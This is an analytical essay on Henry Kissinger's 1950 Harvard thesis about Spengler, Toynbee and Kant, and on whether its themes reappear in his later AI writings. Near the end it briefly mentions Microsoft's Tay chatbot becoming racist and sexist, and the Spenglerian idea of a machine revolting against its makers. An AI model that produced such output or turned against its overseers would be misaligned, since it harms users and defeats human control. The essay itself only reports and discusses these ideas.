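# Henry Kissinger's undergraduate reading of Oswald Spengler and its echoes in his writings on artificial intelligence

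## Spengler's theory of history and the thesis Kissinger wrote about it

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was an American political scientist and diplomat who served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. In 1950, he submitted a senior thesis at Harvard, *The Meaning of History*, on the German writer Oswald Spengler, the British historian Arnold Toynbee and the philosopher Immanuel Kant. From 2018 until his death, he wrote about artificial intelligence in essays and two books, mostly with co-authors. Both the thesis and these later writings show a concern with decline and with how much people can still choose when history seems to proceed on its own. It is harder to establish whether the later work draws on the thesis.

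Kissinger went to Harvard after serving in the army. His family had fled Nazi Germany for New York, and at twenty-one he was present at the liberation of the Ahlem concentration camp. Engelsberg Ideas' *Kissinger*, a biographical essay, links that experience to the thesis's statement that the generation of Buchenwald and the Siberian labour camps "can not talk with the same optimism as its fathers". His supervisor was the political scientist William Yandell Elliott, who worked in Cambridge only two days a week. Samuel Huntington, later a Harvard professor, told The Harvard Crimson about a long wait to see Elliott, which ended when "this pudgy undergraduate", Kissinger, came out after two or three hours with him. Huntington called the finished thesis brilliant.

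The thesis was also enormous, at 388 pages according to the Crimson and almost 400 according to the Claremont Review of Books (2023). In an introductory note to *The Meaning of History*, Kissinger apologised for its "inordinate length". He had already cut whole chapters on Hegel and on Albert Schweitzer, the theologian and doctor, but it was still too long, so he listed the parts that a reader could treat as the thesis proper. These included three parts of the long chapter on Spengler: the metaphysics, the conclusions, and a section headed "Politics, Economics, The Machine". Stolpe Publishing first released the work in early 2023, as a 279-page hardback.

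According to the same note, Kissinger thought that dry analysis falsified Spengler, so he wrote his summaries in something close to Spengler's own style and mostly left out phrases such as "Spengler argues". He put his own comments at the end of each section. A sombre sentence from the middle of a chapter is therefore usually Spengler's opinion in Kissinger's words, and anyone who quotes it as the young Kissinger's own belief has probably misread it.

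The thesis opens with a person looking back over a life. Every step seemed free at the time, but the path now looks inevitable. "Necessity is an attribute of the past," Kissinger wrote, and the puzzle of the thesis is how to reconcile this apparent inevitability with the conviction, present in every act, that we are choosing. Spengler interested him as the writer who had taken historical necessity, the claim that events must happen as they do, almost to its limit.

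### The life of a Culture

Spengler (1880–1936), a private scholar in Munich, had completed a manuscript of the first volume of *The Decline of the West* when the First World War broke out. In it, Spengler (1918) announced an attempt at "predetermining history" by describing the stages that the West had yet to pass through. He replaced the familiar sequence of ancient, medieval and modern with separate Cultures, which he treated as organisms with a youth, a maturity and an old age. An essay on his thought in the Virginia Quarterly Review lists eight, including the Egyptian, the Chinese, the Classical world of Greece and Rome, and the West. Spengler believed that he could predict the future of the youngest from the older ones because they had finished their lives. He thought these lives were driven by Destiny, his word for a Culture's inner direction, rather than by cause and effect. In his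 view, a person can feel Destiny but cannot explain it as a physicist explains a falling stone.

Kissinger begins his summary with Spengler's contrast between plants and animals. A plant merely exists, in rhythm with the seasons, while an animal is also awake, separate from its surroundings and therefore anxious about them. Human beings are both. In a Culture, the rhythm dominates at first, but the waking intellect slowly takes over and people question one thing after another until nothing is left that they live by without asking why.

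Spengler held that a Culture is born at a moment of great fear and longing. He dated the West's birth to the years 900 to 1000, when the end of the world seemed near. A new Culture rejects its neighbours' symbols or gives them new meanings, and forms its own picture of the world. The Classical picture was of the finished body in the present moment, and it gave rise to the statue, the city-state and Euclid's geometry. He called Western Culture Faustian, after Goethe's Faust, because he saw it as driven to master unlimited space and nature. He thought perspective painting, counterpoint, the long-range gun and the voyages of Columbus's age all expressed this drive.

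In Spengler's account, a Culture begins with peasants, nobles and priests. Towns then grow up, and thought there separates from faith, becoming critical and later merely practical. Eventually all the thinking and deciding happens in a few giant cities, and people treat life as a problem to solve, whereas earlier generations had simply lived it. At this point the Culture becomes a Civilization, Spengler's name for the rigid final phase that follows the creative one. As evidence, he claims that philosophy in the grand style ends with Kant, that art turns to sheer size with Wagner because it has lost its greatness, and that the birth rate falls as people begin to look for reasons to have children.

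Spengler thought money is the first force to dominate politics in this phase. The town bourgeoisie fights the crown and nobility in the name of liberty, but its theorists only help people with money take power: "Intellect rejects - money directs". Elections need funds, party machines choose their own successors, and newspapers repeat slogans and suppress unwelcome books by not mentioning them. He even held that voters' influence shrinks as the franchise widens.

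Money then loses its power, and force replaces it. Spengler thought the West had been in a "period of Contending States" since Napoleon, with larger armies, fewer rules and harsher peace terms than in the eighteenth century. This period ends in Caesarism, the late stage in which individuals rule through personal power behind institutions that have lost their meaning. Leaders have private armies. Constitutions survive, but the people's rights no longer have any substance, so rulers take more care to make a show of them.

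Religious faith returns in the same period. Scientists have pursued their questions as far as they can, and their last and most abstract concepts turn out to be only the Culture's early religious myths in modern form. People tire of reason and turn to what Spengler called the Second Religiousness. After that, nothing happens that he would count as history. Villagers go on sowing, praying and burying their dead around half-empty cities while conquerors come and go.

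Readers disagree about how deterministic Spengler's theory is. According to the essay in Virginia Quarterly Review, he thought decline begins only when people choose to let their moral and legal rules slide. That is hard to reconcile with the last page of his second volume, which Kissinger copied out at length. There Spengler writes that the individual has only "the freedom to do the necessary or to do nothing", and that history will complete its task with him or against him. Kissinger considered Spengler a determinist, and it is difficult to read that page any other way.

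### Toynbee and Kant

Arnold Toynbee, whose *A Study of History* Kissinger used in a six-volume edition, also compared civilizations, but he asked why they arise, a question Spengler had left alone. Toynbee answered with his theory of challenge and response. A society meets an ordeal, and if it copes, its solution creates the next challenge, so civilizations grow through repeated success, not on a biological schedule. A creative minority leads and the rest imitate. When the leaders run out of answers, they fall back on force, and the mass beneath them withdraws its loyalty and builds a universal church, which carries the old society's values into the next one. Toynbee hoped that Christianity would save the West. Kissinger found this inconsistent, since in Toynbee's own scheme universal churches appear when a civilization is falling apart. He also thought that no amount of historical data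 could prove a divine purpose.

Kissinger took a distinction between two standpoints from Kant, the German Enlightenment philosopher. Everything we observe, including our own past actions, belongs to a world of appearances in which each event has a cause. But people who act are convinced that they are choosing, and feel bound by duties that would make no sense without choice. Kant concluded that moral experience gives us a knowledge of freedom that observation can neither supply nor refute. Kissinger called this freedom "an inward state" that accompanies all action, and set it against Spengler's necessity. Kant's moral rule, the categorical imperative, tells people to act only on principles that they could will as law for everyone. Kant's view of history follows from this rule. He saw humanity moving, however slowly, towards universal peace and a "kingdom of ends" in which each person both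 makes the law and lives under it.

### The paragraph on the machine

Kissinger writes very little about machinery in the thesis. He mentions it when he describes the Faustian soul, where the machine represents the West's mastery over nature, and again when he discusses war, where he reports Spengler's view that a Civilization comes to judge technical progress largely by its military use. Only one paragraph, near the end of "Politics, Economics, The Machine", is about machinery itself.

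The wording quoted from *The Meaning of History* may be inexact, because the text that circulates free online is a privately curated edition with partly scrambled footnotes. Note 20, for instance, is attached to a sentence about a critic named Beckerath but cites a page of Spengler. The main text looks more reliable. Just after the paragraph about machines, Kissinger copied out Spengler's closing page, and the online transcription of that passage matches the published English translation almost word for word.

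Kissinger's paragraph on the machine directly follows his discussion of the exhaustion of money. He begins, "This, Spengler believes, may be the fate, too" of the machine, so here, at least, he attributes the opinion to Spengler. He writes that no other Culture has remade its surroundings as thoroughly as the West, which has made work and deed its highest ethical ideas. Even Kant's categorical imperative becomes a command to be active. This is Spengler's reading of Kant, and it differs greatly from the one in Kissinger's last chapters. But technical skill, Kissinger continues, is useless "to a soul that has lost its meaning". If the ablest young people stop looking for life's purpose in practical work and retreat into mysticism, and later generations grow obsessed with the "Satanism" of what they have made, nothing can stop the machine's decay. He closes by arguing, against Marx, that the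 intellect rather than labour created the machine.

In this argument, the machinery itself works, but it depends on gifted people who think technical work is worth devoting their lives to, and the supply of such people runs out.

The source is the final chapter, on the machine, of the second volume of *The Decline of the West* (Spengler, 1922). Spengler dismissed the fear that coal would run out. He wrote that industry depended on some hundred thousand highly schooled brains, and above all on the engineer, "the priest of the machine". If "the most gifted minds" came to care more for their souls' health than for worldly power, and a growing sense of the machine's Satanism overpowered them, "then nothing can hinder the end of this grand drama". Kissinger wrote "then nothing can stop the decay". He had admitted in his introductory note to "close reliance on the text" in one or two places, and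 this is evidently one of them.

Spengler meant "Satanism" in a theological sense. He saw a machine as a small cosmos that obeys human will alone, so whoever builds one takes over a role that belonged to God. He thought medieval friars who dreamed of perpetual motion were already close to this sin, and that believers had always felt the machine to be the Devil's. A future generation of engineers, he thought, might come to feel this again and abandon their work.

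Kissinger's paragraph describes people deserting the machine, but it leaves out Spengler's account of the machine escaping its makers. A page earlier in the same chapter, Spengler had written that "Faustian man has become the slave of his creation". In that passage, the machine has forced human numbers and habits onto a path where they can neither stop nor turn back, and it compels the factory owner as much as the worker. Machines also grow quieter and less human in form, and they cover the earth with a web of invisible forces. These are the lines that sound prophetic to a reader in the 2020s, but Kissinger included none of them. He may have been compressing, since he had to cover a nine-page chapter as well as the fate of money.

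### *Man and Technics*

Spengler returned to the subject nine years later in *Man and Technics* (Spengler, 1931) and made it much darker. He had described slavery in 1922, and now he described open revolt: "The creature is rising up against its creator" (in the 2015 revision of the English translation). Man had once fought against nature, he wrote, but now the machine fights against man, and the lord of the world becomes its slave. The passage ends with the image of a fallen victor dragged to death by his own raging team. Spengler also wrote of vanished forests, a changing climate, extinct species, and cities so full of cars that walking is quicker.

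Spengler also repeated his older argument that the strongest talents were tiring of technology and turning to occultism, spiritualism and Indian philosophy, and that soon only second-rate people would be left to run it. He added that the workers were in mutiny and complained, in openly racial terms, that the white nations had given away their industrial secrets to the rest of the world. He saw no way out. "Optimism is cowardice," he wrote, and his model was the Roman soldier who died at his post in Pompeii because nobody had relieved him.

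If Kissinger knew *Man and Technics*, then by the age of twenty-seven he had met the idea of a technology that turns on its makers. His thesis bibliography lists *The Decline of the West* and *The Hour of Decision*, a political book that Spengler published in 1933, but not *Man and Technics*. He may still have read it, since students leave things out of bibliographies and the book was not hard to find. An English translation (1932) had been on sale for eighteen years, and the German works in his bibliography suggest that he could have read the original. Still, he could have written the machine paragraph without it. The word "Satanism", which Kissinger kept, comes from the 1922 passage on the engineers and does not occur in the 1931 passage on their flight.

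The absence of *Man and Technics* may also matter less than it seems to, because Kissinger could find the idea that the machine enslaves its maker in the chapter he was summarising. It appears one page before the lines he paraphrased, but he left it out of his summary.

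## What Kissinger accepted and rejected in Spengler

Kissinger's main disagreement with Spengler stems from the puzzle that opens his thesis, "the paradox of irrevocable action accomplished with the conviction of choice". He thought Spengler had powerfully described the inevitability of past events but neglected the choice. Most of his objections appear in the "Conclusions" to the Spengler chapter.

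Kissinger did not treat Spengler as a crude fatalist. Spengler distinguished Destiny from what he called Incident. In his view, Columbus sailed for Spain rather than France by Incident, and so Madrid set the style of politics for the next centuries. The West was destined to pass from absolutism to revolution, but the revolution broke out in France by Incident. On this account, people can affect where and how a thing happens but not whether it happens. Kissinger agreed that nobody has unlimited choice, since everyone is the product of an age, a nation and an environment. But he denied that anyone could learn what to do from the fixed part of history.

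### The objections

Kissinger compared Spengler's advice to do the necessary or nothing with the psychological theory that everyone seeks pleasure. When someone does something painful, the psychologist replies that the alternative must have been more painful. The theory therefore fits any past action but can't predict future ones. Spengler's advice has the same defect, because people only find out what was necessary afterwards.

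Kissinger's main example was Nazism, which had fallen only a few years earlier. He granted that Germany in the 1920s was desperate for something to hold on to. But he thought that none of Hitler's lieutenants could have unleashed the same forces, and that small incidents had saved Hitler many times. Whatever historians conclude about the necessity of Nazism, nobody in 1933 could have used that necessity to predict events or choose a course of action. He also took from Tolstoy the point that an act looks more determined the longer ago it happened, because people forget the alternatives.

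This is convincing as an account of how people decide, but it does not refute determinism, and Kissinger did not claim that it did. He wrote that the question of historical necessity "can be safely left unsettled", since our experience of freedom prejudges it. A determinist would answer that the experience may be an illusion, and Kissinger offers little response to that objection.

Kissinger also underrates what a forecast can do. He likened Spengler to a physician who tells a patient that a cancer is incurable, but a patient who hears this may well change his plans. Spengler wanted that kind of effect, and in the introduction to *The Decline of the West* he hoped that his book would turn young people from lyric poetry to technology. Knowing what must happen would therefore help people decide how to act, if they knew it in time.

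Kissinger thought Spengler offered only one standard for judging which actions were necessary, which was whether they succeeded. He tested it on religious history. Christ's mission to Jerusalem ended on the cross and was, at that moment, a miserable failure. The reformer Jan Huss died at the stake in Constance, while Luther split the Church a century later. Kissinger asked whether Huss's action was unnecessary even if Luther would have been impossible without him, and whether Luther would turn out to have been a mere Incident if Protestantism one day disappeared.

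Kissinger's best argument is probably that success cannot show which actions were necessary, because the verdict on an action changes depending on when it is judged. This argument does not depend on Kant or on any theory of free will. Spengler could reply that Destiny concerns whole Cultures, not the victories of individuals, but then he could not tell individuals what to do.

Kissinger next criticised the idea that each Culture is sealed off from the others. Spengler held that Cultures cannot understand one another's symbols, yet he wrote two volumes interpreting the symbols of other Cultures. Kissinger also thought that when a young Culture adopts foreign forms, they shape it, whatever new meaning it gives them. The West may have adapted Christianity to its own needs, but it also took over an organised church with a Greek and Roman heritage, which then influenced the whole of Western history.

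Kissinger also found an inconsistency in Spengler's timetable, which has every Culture pass through the same political stages. If each Culture spends its life realising its own symbol, their political histories should differ as much as their symbols do. Both criticisms start from Spengler's own premises. Kissinger added that Spengler had seriously examined only three Cultures: the Western, the Classical and the "Magian" Culture of the Near East. That makes the evidence thin but does not contradict the theory.

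Finally, Kissinger rejected Spengler's comparison of a Culture to a living body. He held that old age in a person is largely a physical condition, and that a Culture has no body to wear out, though he asserted this more than he argued it. The objection removes Spengler's reason for giving Cultures a fixed lifespan, but it does not refute his historical evidence. Kissinger conceded that all the Cultures Spengler treated, apart from the West, had disintegrated.

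### What he kept

Kissinger was impatient with critics who simply called Spengler a pessimist. One of them, V. S. Yarros, had cited the West's progress in social legislation and political liberty. Kissinger remarked that Yarros's article appeared on the eve of the West's most "demoniac outburst". He wrote in his last chapter that "no civilization has yet been permanent", and he thought it useless to deny this just because it was unwelcome.

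Kissinger replaced Spengler's biological ageing with a process of disenchantment. In his account, a civilization faces a succession of problems, and each solution takes away some of its ability to feel what the problem meant, so it responds to the next one with less intensity. "The League of Nations was a dream," he wrote, while the United Nations was merely a technical clearing house and might last longer for that reason. The succession of problems comes from Toynbee's theory of challenge and response, which Kissinger thought correct but incomplete, while the disenchantment is much closer to Spengler.

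Kissinger looked for Spengler's pattern of growth and decay in epic poetry. He thought Homer and Dante still marvel at the world, whereas Virgil and Milton find it familiar and disappointing. But he saw freedom growing from one poet to the next. Homer's heroes can only accept a blind fate, Virgil's hero acts from duty, Dante finds God's will behind necessity, and Milton places the individual conscience above everything else. A later age may therefore have less joy in life but a deeper idea of freedom, which Spengler's single curve can't account for.

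Near the end of the thesis, Kissinger admits that "the bliss of Dante" has gone from our civilization. But this, he writes, describes "merely a fact of decline and not its necessity". He is denying that decline determines how anyone must live, not promising that the West can save itself. A few lines later, he says that these may be tired times and that we cannot demand immortality as a condition for giving life a meaning. Elsewhere he writes of the "certainty of transitoriness".

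Kissinger does not quite face a difficulty here. If solving problems wears out a civilization's ability to respond, then every civilization that solves its problems is ageing, and disenchantment begins to look like another kind of necessity. Kissinger hedges by writing that ageing "may well be" of this kind. He then says that abstract argument cannot help further, since people must adopt some attitude towards life whatever the state of their Culture.

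### Inward freedom and the recognition of limits

Kissinger gives his own answer in the last chapter, "The Sense of Responsibility", where he distinguishes objective necessity from inward necessity. Objective necessity consists of the causal laws that reason discovers, and knowing them gives people power over their surroundings. Inward necessity is what a person accepts from within, above all the limits that come with being human and not God. Kissinger's example is Achilles, who is a prisoner of the prophecy of his early death while he rages against it. Once Achilles accepts the prophecy, the choice between a short heroic life and a long ordinary one no longer matters, and he is free.

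Kissinger admired Spinoza but thought that an attitude of acceptance alone did not tell people how to behave, so he turned to Kant's categorical imperative for guidance. In his view, people who recognise limits will be tolerant, because they will not mistake their own hopes for the pattern of reality and will treat others as ends. He thought tolerance could also come from prudence, as in Hobbes, where people keep the peace because they are weak and need each other, but he considered this kind inferior because it rests only on calculation.

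Kissinger accepted Kant's moral law but not Kant's assurance that history would fulfil it. In *Eternal Peace*, Kant had argued that nature drives selfish people towards law and peace through their conflicts, and that even "a people of devils" could establish a state if they were intelligent. Kissinger replied that if nature will bring about peace anyway, the duty to work for it loses its meaning, and human will becomes a tool of the same kind of necessity he had rejected in Spengler.

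The Harvard political scientist Carl Friedrich had defended Kant by arguing that he needed to show peace could be achieved, because he held that morality can only require what is possible. Kissinger answered that only an infinite mind could prove peace impossible, so the duty holds without proof that peace is possible. Even such a proof would not show that peace is inevitable. He had also found an inconsistency in Kant. In the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant called it arbitrary to think that driftwood reaches the Arctic for the benefit of the people there, but he used almost the same argument in *Eternal Peace*.

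In the same chapter, Kissinger attacks the modern faith in expertise. Once people lose both their wonder at nature and their romantic longing for it, he writes, "life emerges as but a technical problem". They search for economic panaceas and believe that "just one more formula" will relieve their bafflement. Much of this is Spengler's portrait of a late Civilization. Unlike Spengler, who offered no remedy, Kissinger appeals to individual responsibility. He was not hostile to science. He praised the physicists' achievements and thought reason could help build institutions that leave room for inward experience.

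Kissinger distrusted the measurement of people. In a footnote on psychologists' use of statistics, he says that a correlation of 85% seems to classify 85% of the subjects correctly but in fact classifies each individual 85% correctly, and that the remainder is the person's individuality. He concludes that statistics "are always a confession of doubt". Both readings are wrong, because a correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together across a group. The mistake does not undermine his philosophical claim that action springs from what is unique in a person, which a regularity across many people cannot capture.

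In another footnote, Kissinger admits that the experience of freedom "can not be proved", which is the weakest point of his position. He says that anyone who lacks this experience will discuss democracy only as a question of economic efficiency, while someone who has it would reject totalitarianism even if totalitarianism were more efficient. For this reason he doubted that conferences with Russia could resolve every difference. They might produce an understanding based on circumstances, which a later assessment could overturn, but they could not reconcile opposing basic attitudes.

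### Rival readings of the thesis

Scholars have mostly argued about what Kissinger owed to Kant. Peter Dickson wrote a book on the question, *Kissinger and the Meaning of History* (1978). According to *Kissinger Remembers* (Smith 1980), a review of Kissinger's memoirs, Dickson argued that Kissinger's thesis misreads Kant's metaphysics and ethics but that Kant remained vital to his policies. The charge of misreading is easy to support. Kissinger says in the thesis that the experience behind morality does not come from rational reflection and must therefore be "a mystic attitude", whereas Kant based the moral law on reason and distrusted claims to mystical insight.

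Michael Smith doubted that Kissinger's memoirs showed a statesman wrestling with philosophy. He thought the thesis mattered for its view of freedom, its celebration of personality in history and, above all, its treatment of ethics as an inward state that nobody else can judge. He called this conception one of "extraordinary hubris" and believed it helped to explain Kissinger's unshakeable moral certainty in office.

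In his thesis, Kissinger considers the danger that people with an absolute inner conviction will force it on everyone who disagrees. He answers that a genuine experience of freedom includes recognizing limits. Smith's charge of hubris is therefore too simple, since humility is supposed to be the content of the experience. But Smith is right that there is no outside check. Only the person concerned can say whether they have recognized their limits, and a statesman may be mistaken about that.

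In *Henry Kissinger and the American Approach to Foreign Policy*, Gregory Cleva (1989) saw more of Spengler's influence on Kissinger. He thought Kissinger took from Spengler a tragic vision and a sense of history as movement and growth, then used Kant to restore the element of choice, which fits the thesis well. Cleva also thought that Toynbee's analysis of how civilizations break down had heavily influenced Kissinger's writings, so Kissinger's later remarks about decline need not come from Spengler.

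Niall Ferguson (2015) stressed in *The Idealist*, the first volume of his biography, that Kissinger had passed over the obvious question of historical causation for the harder one of free will. Ferguson defines idealism as the philosophical view that we cannot strictly prove the reality of external objects, in a passage reproduced in the Claremont Review of Books' *Regarding Henry*. He did not use the term to mean that Kissinger was a crusader for democracy. The thesis partly supports the label, since Kissinger denies in it that facts are absolute and says that each culture constructs its own picture of reality. But his main concern was freedom rather than the reality of external objects. The reviewer in Boston Review's *Kissinger, 1923–1968* complained that Ferguson seemed to rest the label on little more than an undergraduate's interest in Kant.

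*The Search for Purpose*, a graduate thesis at Brandeis University, also takes the idealist side and follows four themes through Kissinger's early work. Three of them, individual agency, purposeful action and the pursuit of ideals within limits, are clear in his writing from 1950. The fourth, optimism about human nature, is harder to find in Kissinger, who had just written about Buchenwald.

Mirco Reimer argues in an essay on Kissinger and Germany that Spengler's pessimism left a lasting impression on Kissinger. In *Kissinger's Shadow* (2015), Greg Grandin also argues that Kissinger owed a lasting debt to Spengler. According to Reimer, Kissinger first encountered the works of Kant and Spengler in the army, through long conversations in German with Fritz Kraemer, an older émigré who became his mentor. As later evidence of Spengler's influence, Reimer cites Kissinger's 1961 remark that nothing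 is harder for Americans to understand than "the possibility of tragedy".

Kissinger had reasons besides Spengler to believe in tragedy. He was a refugee who had lost many relatives in the Holocaust, and Reimer traces his sense of tragedy partly to his own experience. A general gloom about history is therefore weak evidence of Spengler's influence. A specific idea, such as that a civilization ages by losing its creative powers, would be better evidence, although that idea might also have come from Toynbee.

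### Decline as a political question

Kissinger returned to the subject as secretary of state. In an interview on 5 and 6 October 1974, James Reston of The New York Times asked him whether his thought was essentially tragic. Kissinger said that he thought of himself more as a historian than as a statesman, and that a historian had to know that "every civilization that has ever existed has ultimately collapsed". A statesman, however, he said, "has to act on the assumption that problems must be solved". The transcript appears in the *Department of State Bulletin* (1974).

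Up to this point Kissinger was restating his thesis in plainer English, but he then went further. He told Reston that it is no help to any one generation to know that all societies have declined, and that decline is usually "traceable to a loss of creativity and inspiration and therefore avoidable". In 1950 he had left open whether decline was necessary and looked for freedom in a person's attitude, but by 1974 he was making a claim about the causes of decline that suited a man in office. The words "creativity" and "inspiration" recall Toynbee's creative minority more than Spengler.

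In another answer, he applied the old argument about necessity to foreign policy. The hardest decisions, he said, are those "whose necessity you cannot prove when the decisions are made". By the time the public can see the danger, it may be too late to act, so leaders need a certain amount of trust. Unlike Spengler, he made the collapse of Western civilization conditional. According to the State Department transcript, he warned that it was "almost certain to disintegrate" unless countries recognised how much they depended on one another for such things as energy and food.

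Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy under Nixon and clashed with Kissinger from the start, gave a more damaging account of Kissinger's views. Thompson's *Did Henry Kissinger Really Plan ‘An Accident’ for Bud Zumwalt?* quotes the notes Zumwalt took on a long talk the two men had on a train in November 1970. According to the notes, Kissinger felt that the United States had "passed its historic high point like so many earlier civilizations". He thought Americans had only themselves to blame, because they lacked the stamina to stay the course against the Russians, who were "Sparta to our Athens".

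Zumwalt printed the notes on the back cover of his memoirs, *On Watch*, which Kirkus Reviews dates to May 1976. He was then running for the Senate in Virginia and campaigning largely against Kissinger's policies. Thompson reports that Kissinger denounced his "contemptible falsehoods".

Ronald Reagan, who was challenging President Ford for the Republican nomination, made a similar accusation on television that March. He quoted Kissinger as saying that the day of the United States was past and today was the day of the Soviet Union. Kissinger's aide Lawrence Eagleburger called the quotation "pure invention". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 15 April 1976 records Kissinger telling Ford that he planned to answer Reagan on optimism and pessimism by saying "it is tough, but we can make it if we work at it".

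Neither side in the Zumwalt dispute was neutral. Zumwalt wrote his notes at the time, which makes them more credible, but he was an angry opponent who published them during a campaign. Kissinger had reason to deny them in an election year. The phrase about earlier civilizations sounds like him, and he had said something close to it in public in 1974. But even if the notes are accurate, Kissinger was blaming decline on a failure of will, whereas Spengler thought no amount of stamina could have prevented it.

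## Kissinger's turn to technology and The Age of AI, 2014 to 2021

Kissinger was ninety-one when he published *World Order* (2014), a history of how states have tried to keep the peace. In a chapter on technology and human consciousness, he worried that people who can look anything up may stop turning information into knowledge and judgement. He also recalled his thesis at the end of the book, four years before his first essay on AI. He wrote that in his youth he had been brash enough to think he could pronounce on "The Meaning of History", but had since learned that people have to discover that meaning rather than declare it.

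Kissinger also still distrusted claims about where history must go. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kissinger's World Order* (2014), he thought it an illusion that the collapse of Communism ensured democracy and free enterprise would become universal. In a passage that a reader copied on Douban, a Chinese book site, he wrote that every era produces "demonic individuals" and that statesmen must prevent their rise to power. This recalls his 1950 argument that Nazism had depended on Hitler himself and on a run of small incidents. John Ferguson's student paper *The Fifth World Order* (2021) quotes the epilogue to *On China* (2011), where Kissinger wrote that great achievements come from "commitment, not resignation to the inevitable".

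Kissinger did think that international orders wear out. SuperSummary's study guide to *World Order* reports his view that each one eventually faces problems that require a new definition of legitimacy or a new balance of power. But this pattern does not follow Spengler's timetable, and it leaves statesmen room to act.

### "How the Enlightenment Ends"

Kissinger came to artificial intelligence almost by accident. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic, he recalled that he was about to skip a session on AI at a transatlantic conference when its opening made him stay. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge the champions of Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. The program had learned its skill by playing innumerable games against itself, rather than having it programmed in.

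Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post for The Times of Israel, places this at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private gathering of politicians and business leaders. He says that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, persuaded Kissinger to attend. Kissinger himself dated it to "three years ago," which points to 2015. That fits better, since the program, AlphaGo, had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol by the spring of 2016.

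The essay's argument starts with the printing press, which helped people search for empirical knowledge instead of relying on religious doctrine. An Age of Reason, whose thinkers shaped the present world order, thus gradually replaced an Age of Religion. Kissinger thought the internet was already undoing this. "Individuals turn into data, and data become regnant," he wrote. He argued that internet users look for facts that meet an immediate need and seldom ask what the facts mean. Social media surrounds them with other people's opinions, and they lose the solitude they need to form convictions and find the strength to act on them. Political leaders, under pressure from many small groups, have no time to reflect.

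Kissinger argued that automation deals with means, but AI deals with ends because "it establishes its own objectives". He was wrong, at least about the programs he described. AlphaGo, for example, found its own moves, but its engineers had given it the goal of winning.

His three main worries do not depend on that mistake. The first is that a machine may misinterpret its instructions because it lacks context. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, was supposed to make friendly conversation but became racist and sexist. The second is that a machine may change how people think. Go players had wanted to learn something they could use elsewhere in life, whereas the program's only goal was to win, and its success changed the game for everyone. The third is that a machine may reach the right result but be unable to explain it. Kissinger imagined a driverless car that must kill either a grandparent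 or a child. If the car could truthfully explain its choice, it would probably cite mathematical principles, not human ones.

The last worry is the most important in the essay. Kissinger wrote that civilizations have always had some way to explain the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. If machines surpass human powers of explanation, societies may no longer be able to interpret the world in terms meaningful to them. He thought the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology then spread, whereas the present age had produced "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". He wanted a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to start looking for one.

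Despite its title (magazine editors usually write these), the essay presents the end of the Enlightenment as a risk. Kissinger says that we are "in danger of losing" the capacity to think, phrases his darkest thoughts as questions, and closes by warning that if Americans do not start soon, they will find they started too late. If a law of history made that end inevitable, there would be no reason to hurry. His warning is closer to what he told James Reston in 1974, that leaders must act before they can prove the need.

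The essay does not name Spengler, Toynbee or Kant either. Its complaint about the internet is the part that most resembles the thesis. In 1950 Kissinger had objected to treating life as a technical problem and individuals as statistics, and he makes much the same objections here. He calls the lonely road to a conviction "the essence of creativity", which also recalls his remark to Reston that civilizations decline when they lose their creativity. But this complaint was familiar by 2018. Ten years earlier, in the same magazine, Nicholas Carr had argued, without drawing on Spengler, that the web was destroying people's capacity for concentration.

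Kissinger moved away from Spengler on one point. In *Man and Technics*, the creature rises up against its creator. Kissinger regarded the idea of AI "turning on its creators" as science fiction and thought misunderstanding was the likelier danger.

### The Incas

Near the start of the essay, Kissinger writes that after the talk on Go he wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them".

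Spengler had written about another Spanish conquest, that of Mexico, which he considered an accident. In his view, a small band of adventurers had destroyed a living Culture as a passerby might knock the head off a sunflower. The thesis discusses this view and compares it with the collapse of the Maya, which Spengler regarded as necessary because the Maya, unlike the Aztecs, had come to the end of their course.

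By that standard, the Incas belong with the Aztecs. If humanity goes their way, it will be because it met something stronger that it could not understand, not because it grew old or lost its creative powers. Anyone who reads Kissinger's sentence as an echo of *The Decline of the West* therefore has to explain why he chose the kind of ending that Spengler classed as an exception.

The comparison is also awkward because the Spaniards arrived from across an ocean, whereas people are building AI themselves. Spengler would probably have called it a thoroughly Faustian invention. Incomprehension was only part of the Incas' trouble, since smallpox and a civil war had weakened them before Pizarro attacked. Kissinger gave the comparison half a sentence and did not connect it with his thesis. The conquest of the Americas was already a stock example. In 2010, Stephen Hawking had used Columbus's landing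 to warn against contact with aliens.

The philosopher Yuk Hui does connect the whole essay with the thesis. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, Hui (2019) calls the similarities between Kissinger and Spengler "far from coincidental", since Kissinger wrote his thesis on Spengler. As evidence, he quotes Kissinger's lines about transitoriness and "the fatedness of history". These lines are in the thesis, but Hui omits Kissinger's reply that decline does not determine how anyone must live. He also reads the essay as a description of the West after its high point, although it is about human reason in general and hardly mentions the West's place among civilizations.

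Hui himself disagrees with Kissinger that the Enlightenment has ended. He argues that modern technology continues to spread the Enlightenment's universal claims, and that all countries now measure themselves by one technological timetable that began in Europe.

### From one author to three

In 2019, The Atlantic published Kissinger's next essay on the subject, *The Metamorphosis*, written with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is more technical and practical than the previous essay. *The Metamorphosis* suggests auditing AI systems, keeping people involved in high-stakes work such as reading X-rays, and programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions. It also tacitly withdraws Kissinger's earlier claim about objectives, stating that AI has no "independently developed intent or goals".

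Their book, *The Age of AI* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021), followed two years later. They write as "we" nearly throughout and do not say who drafted which chapter. In the preface, they say only that they differ "to some degree" in their optimism. They also thank Meredith Potter there, who "augments Kissinger's intellectual pursuits", for helping to turn "our ideas" into articles in 2018 and 2019. A library catalogue record for the book also names Schuyler Schouten.

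The preface also makes it harder to attribute the 2018 essay to Kissinger alone. He was its only signatory, but Potter helped with it, and *The Metamorphosis* describes him, Schmidt and Huttenlocher as having met for three years by 2019, so he had been talking to them before he wrote the essay. It is still the better evidence for his own views, because he wrote it in the first person, admitted his "lack of technical competence", and made an error that his later co-authors would probably have caught.

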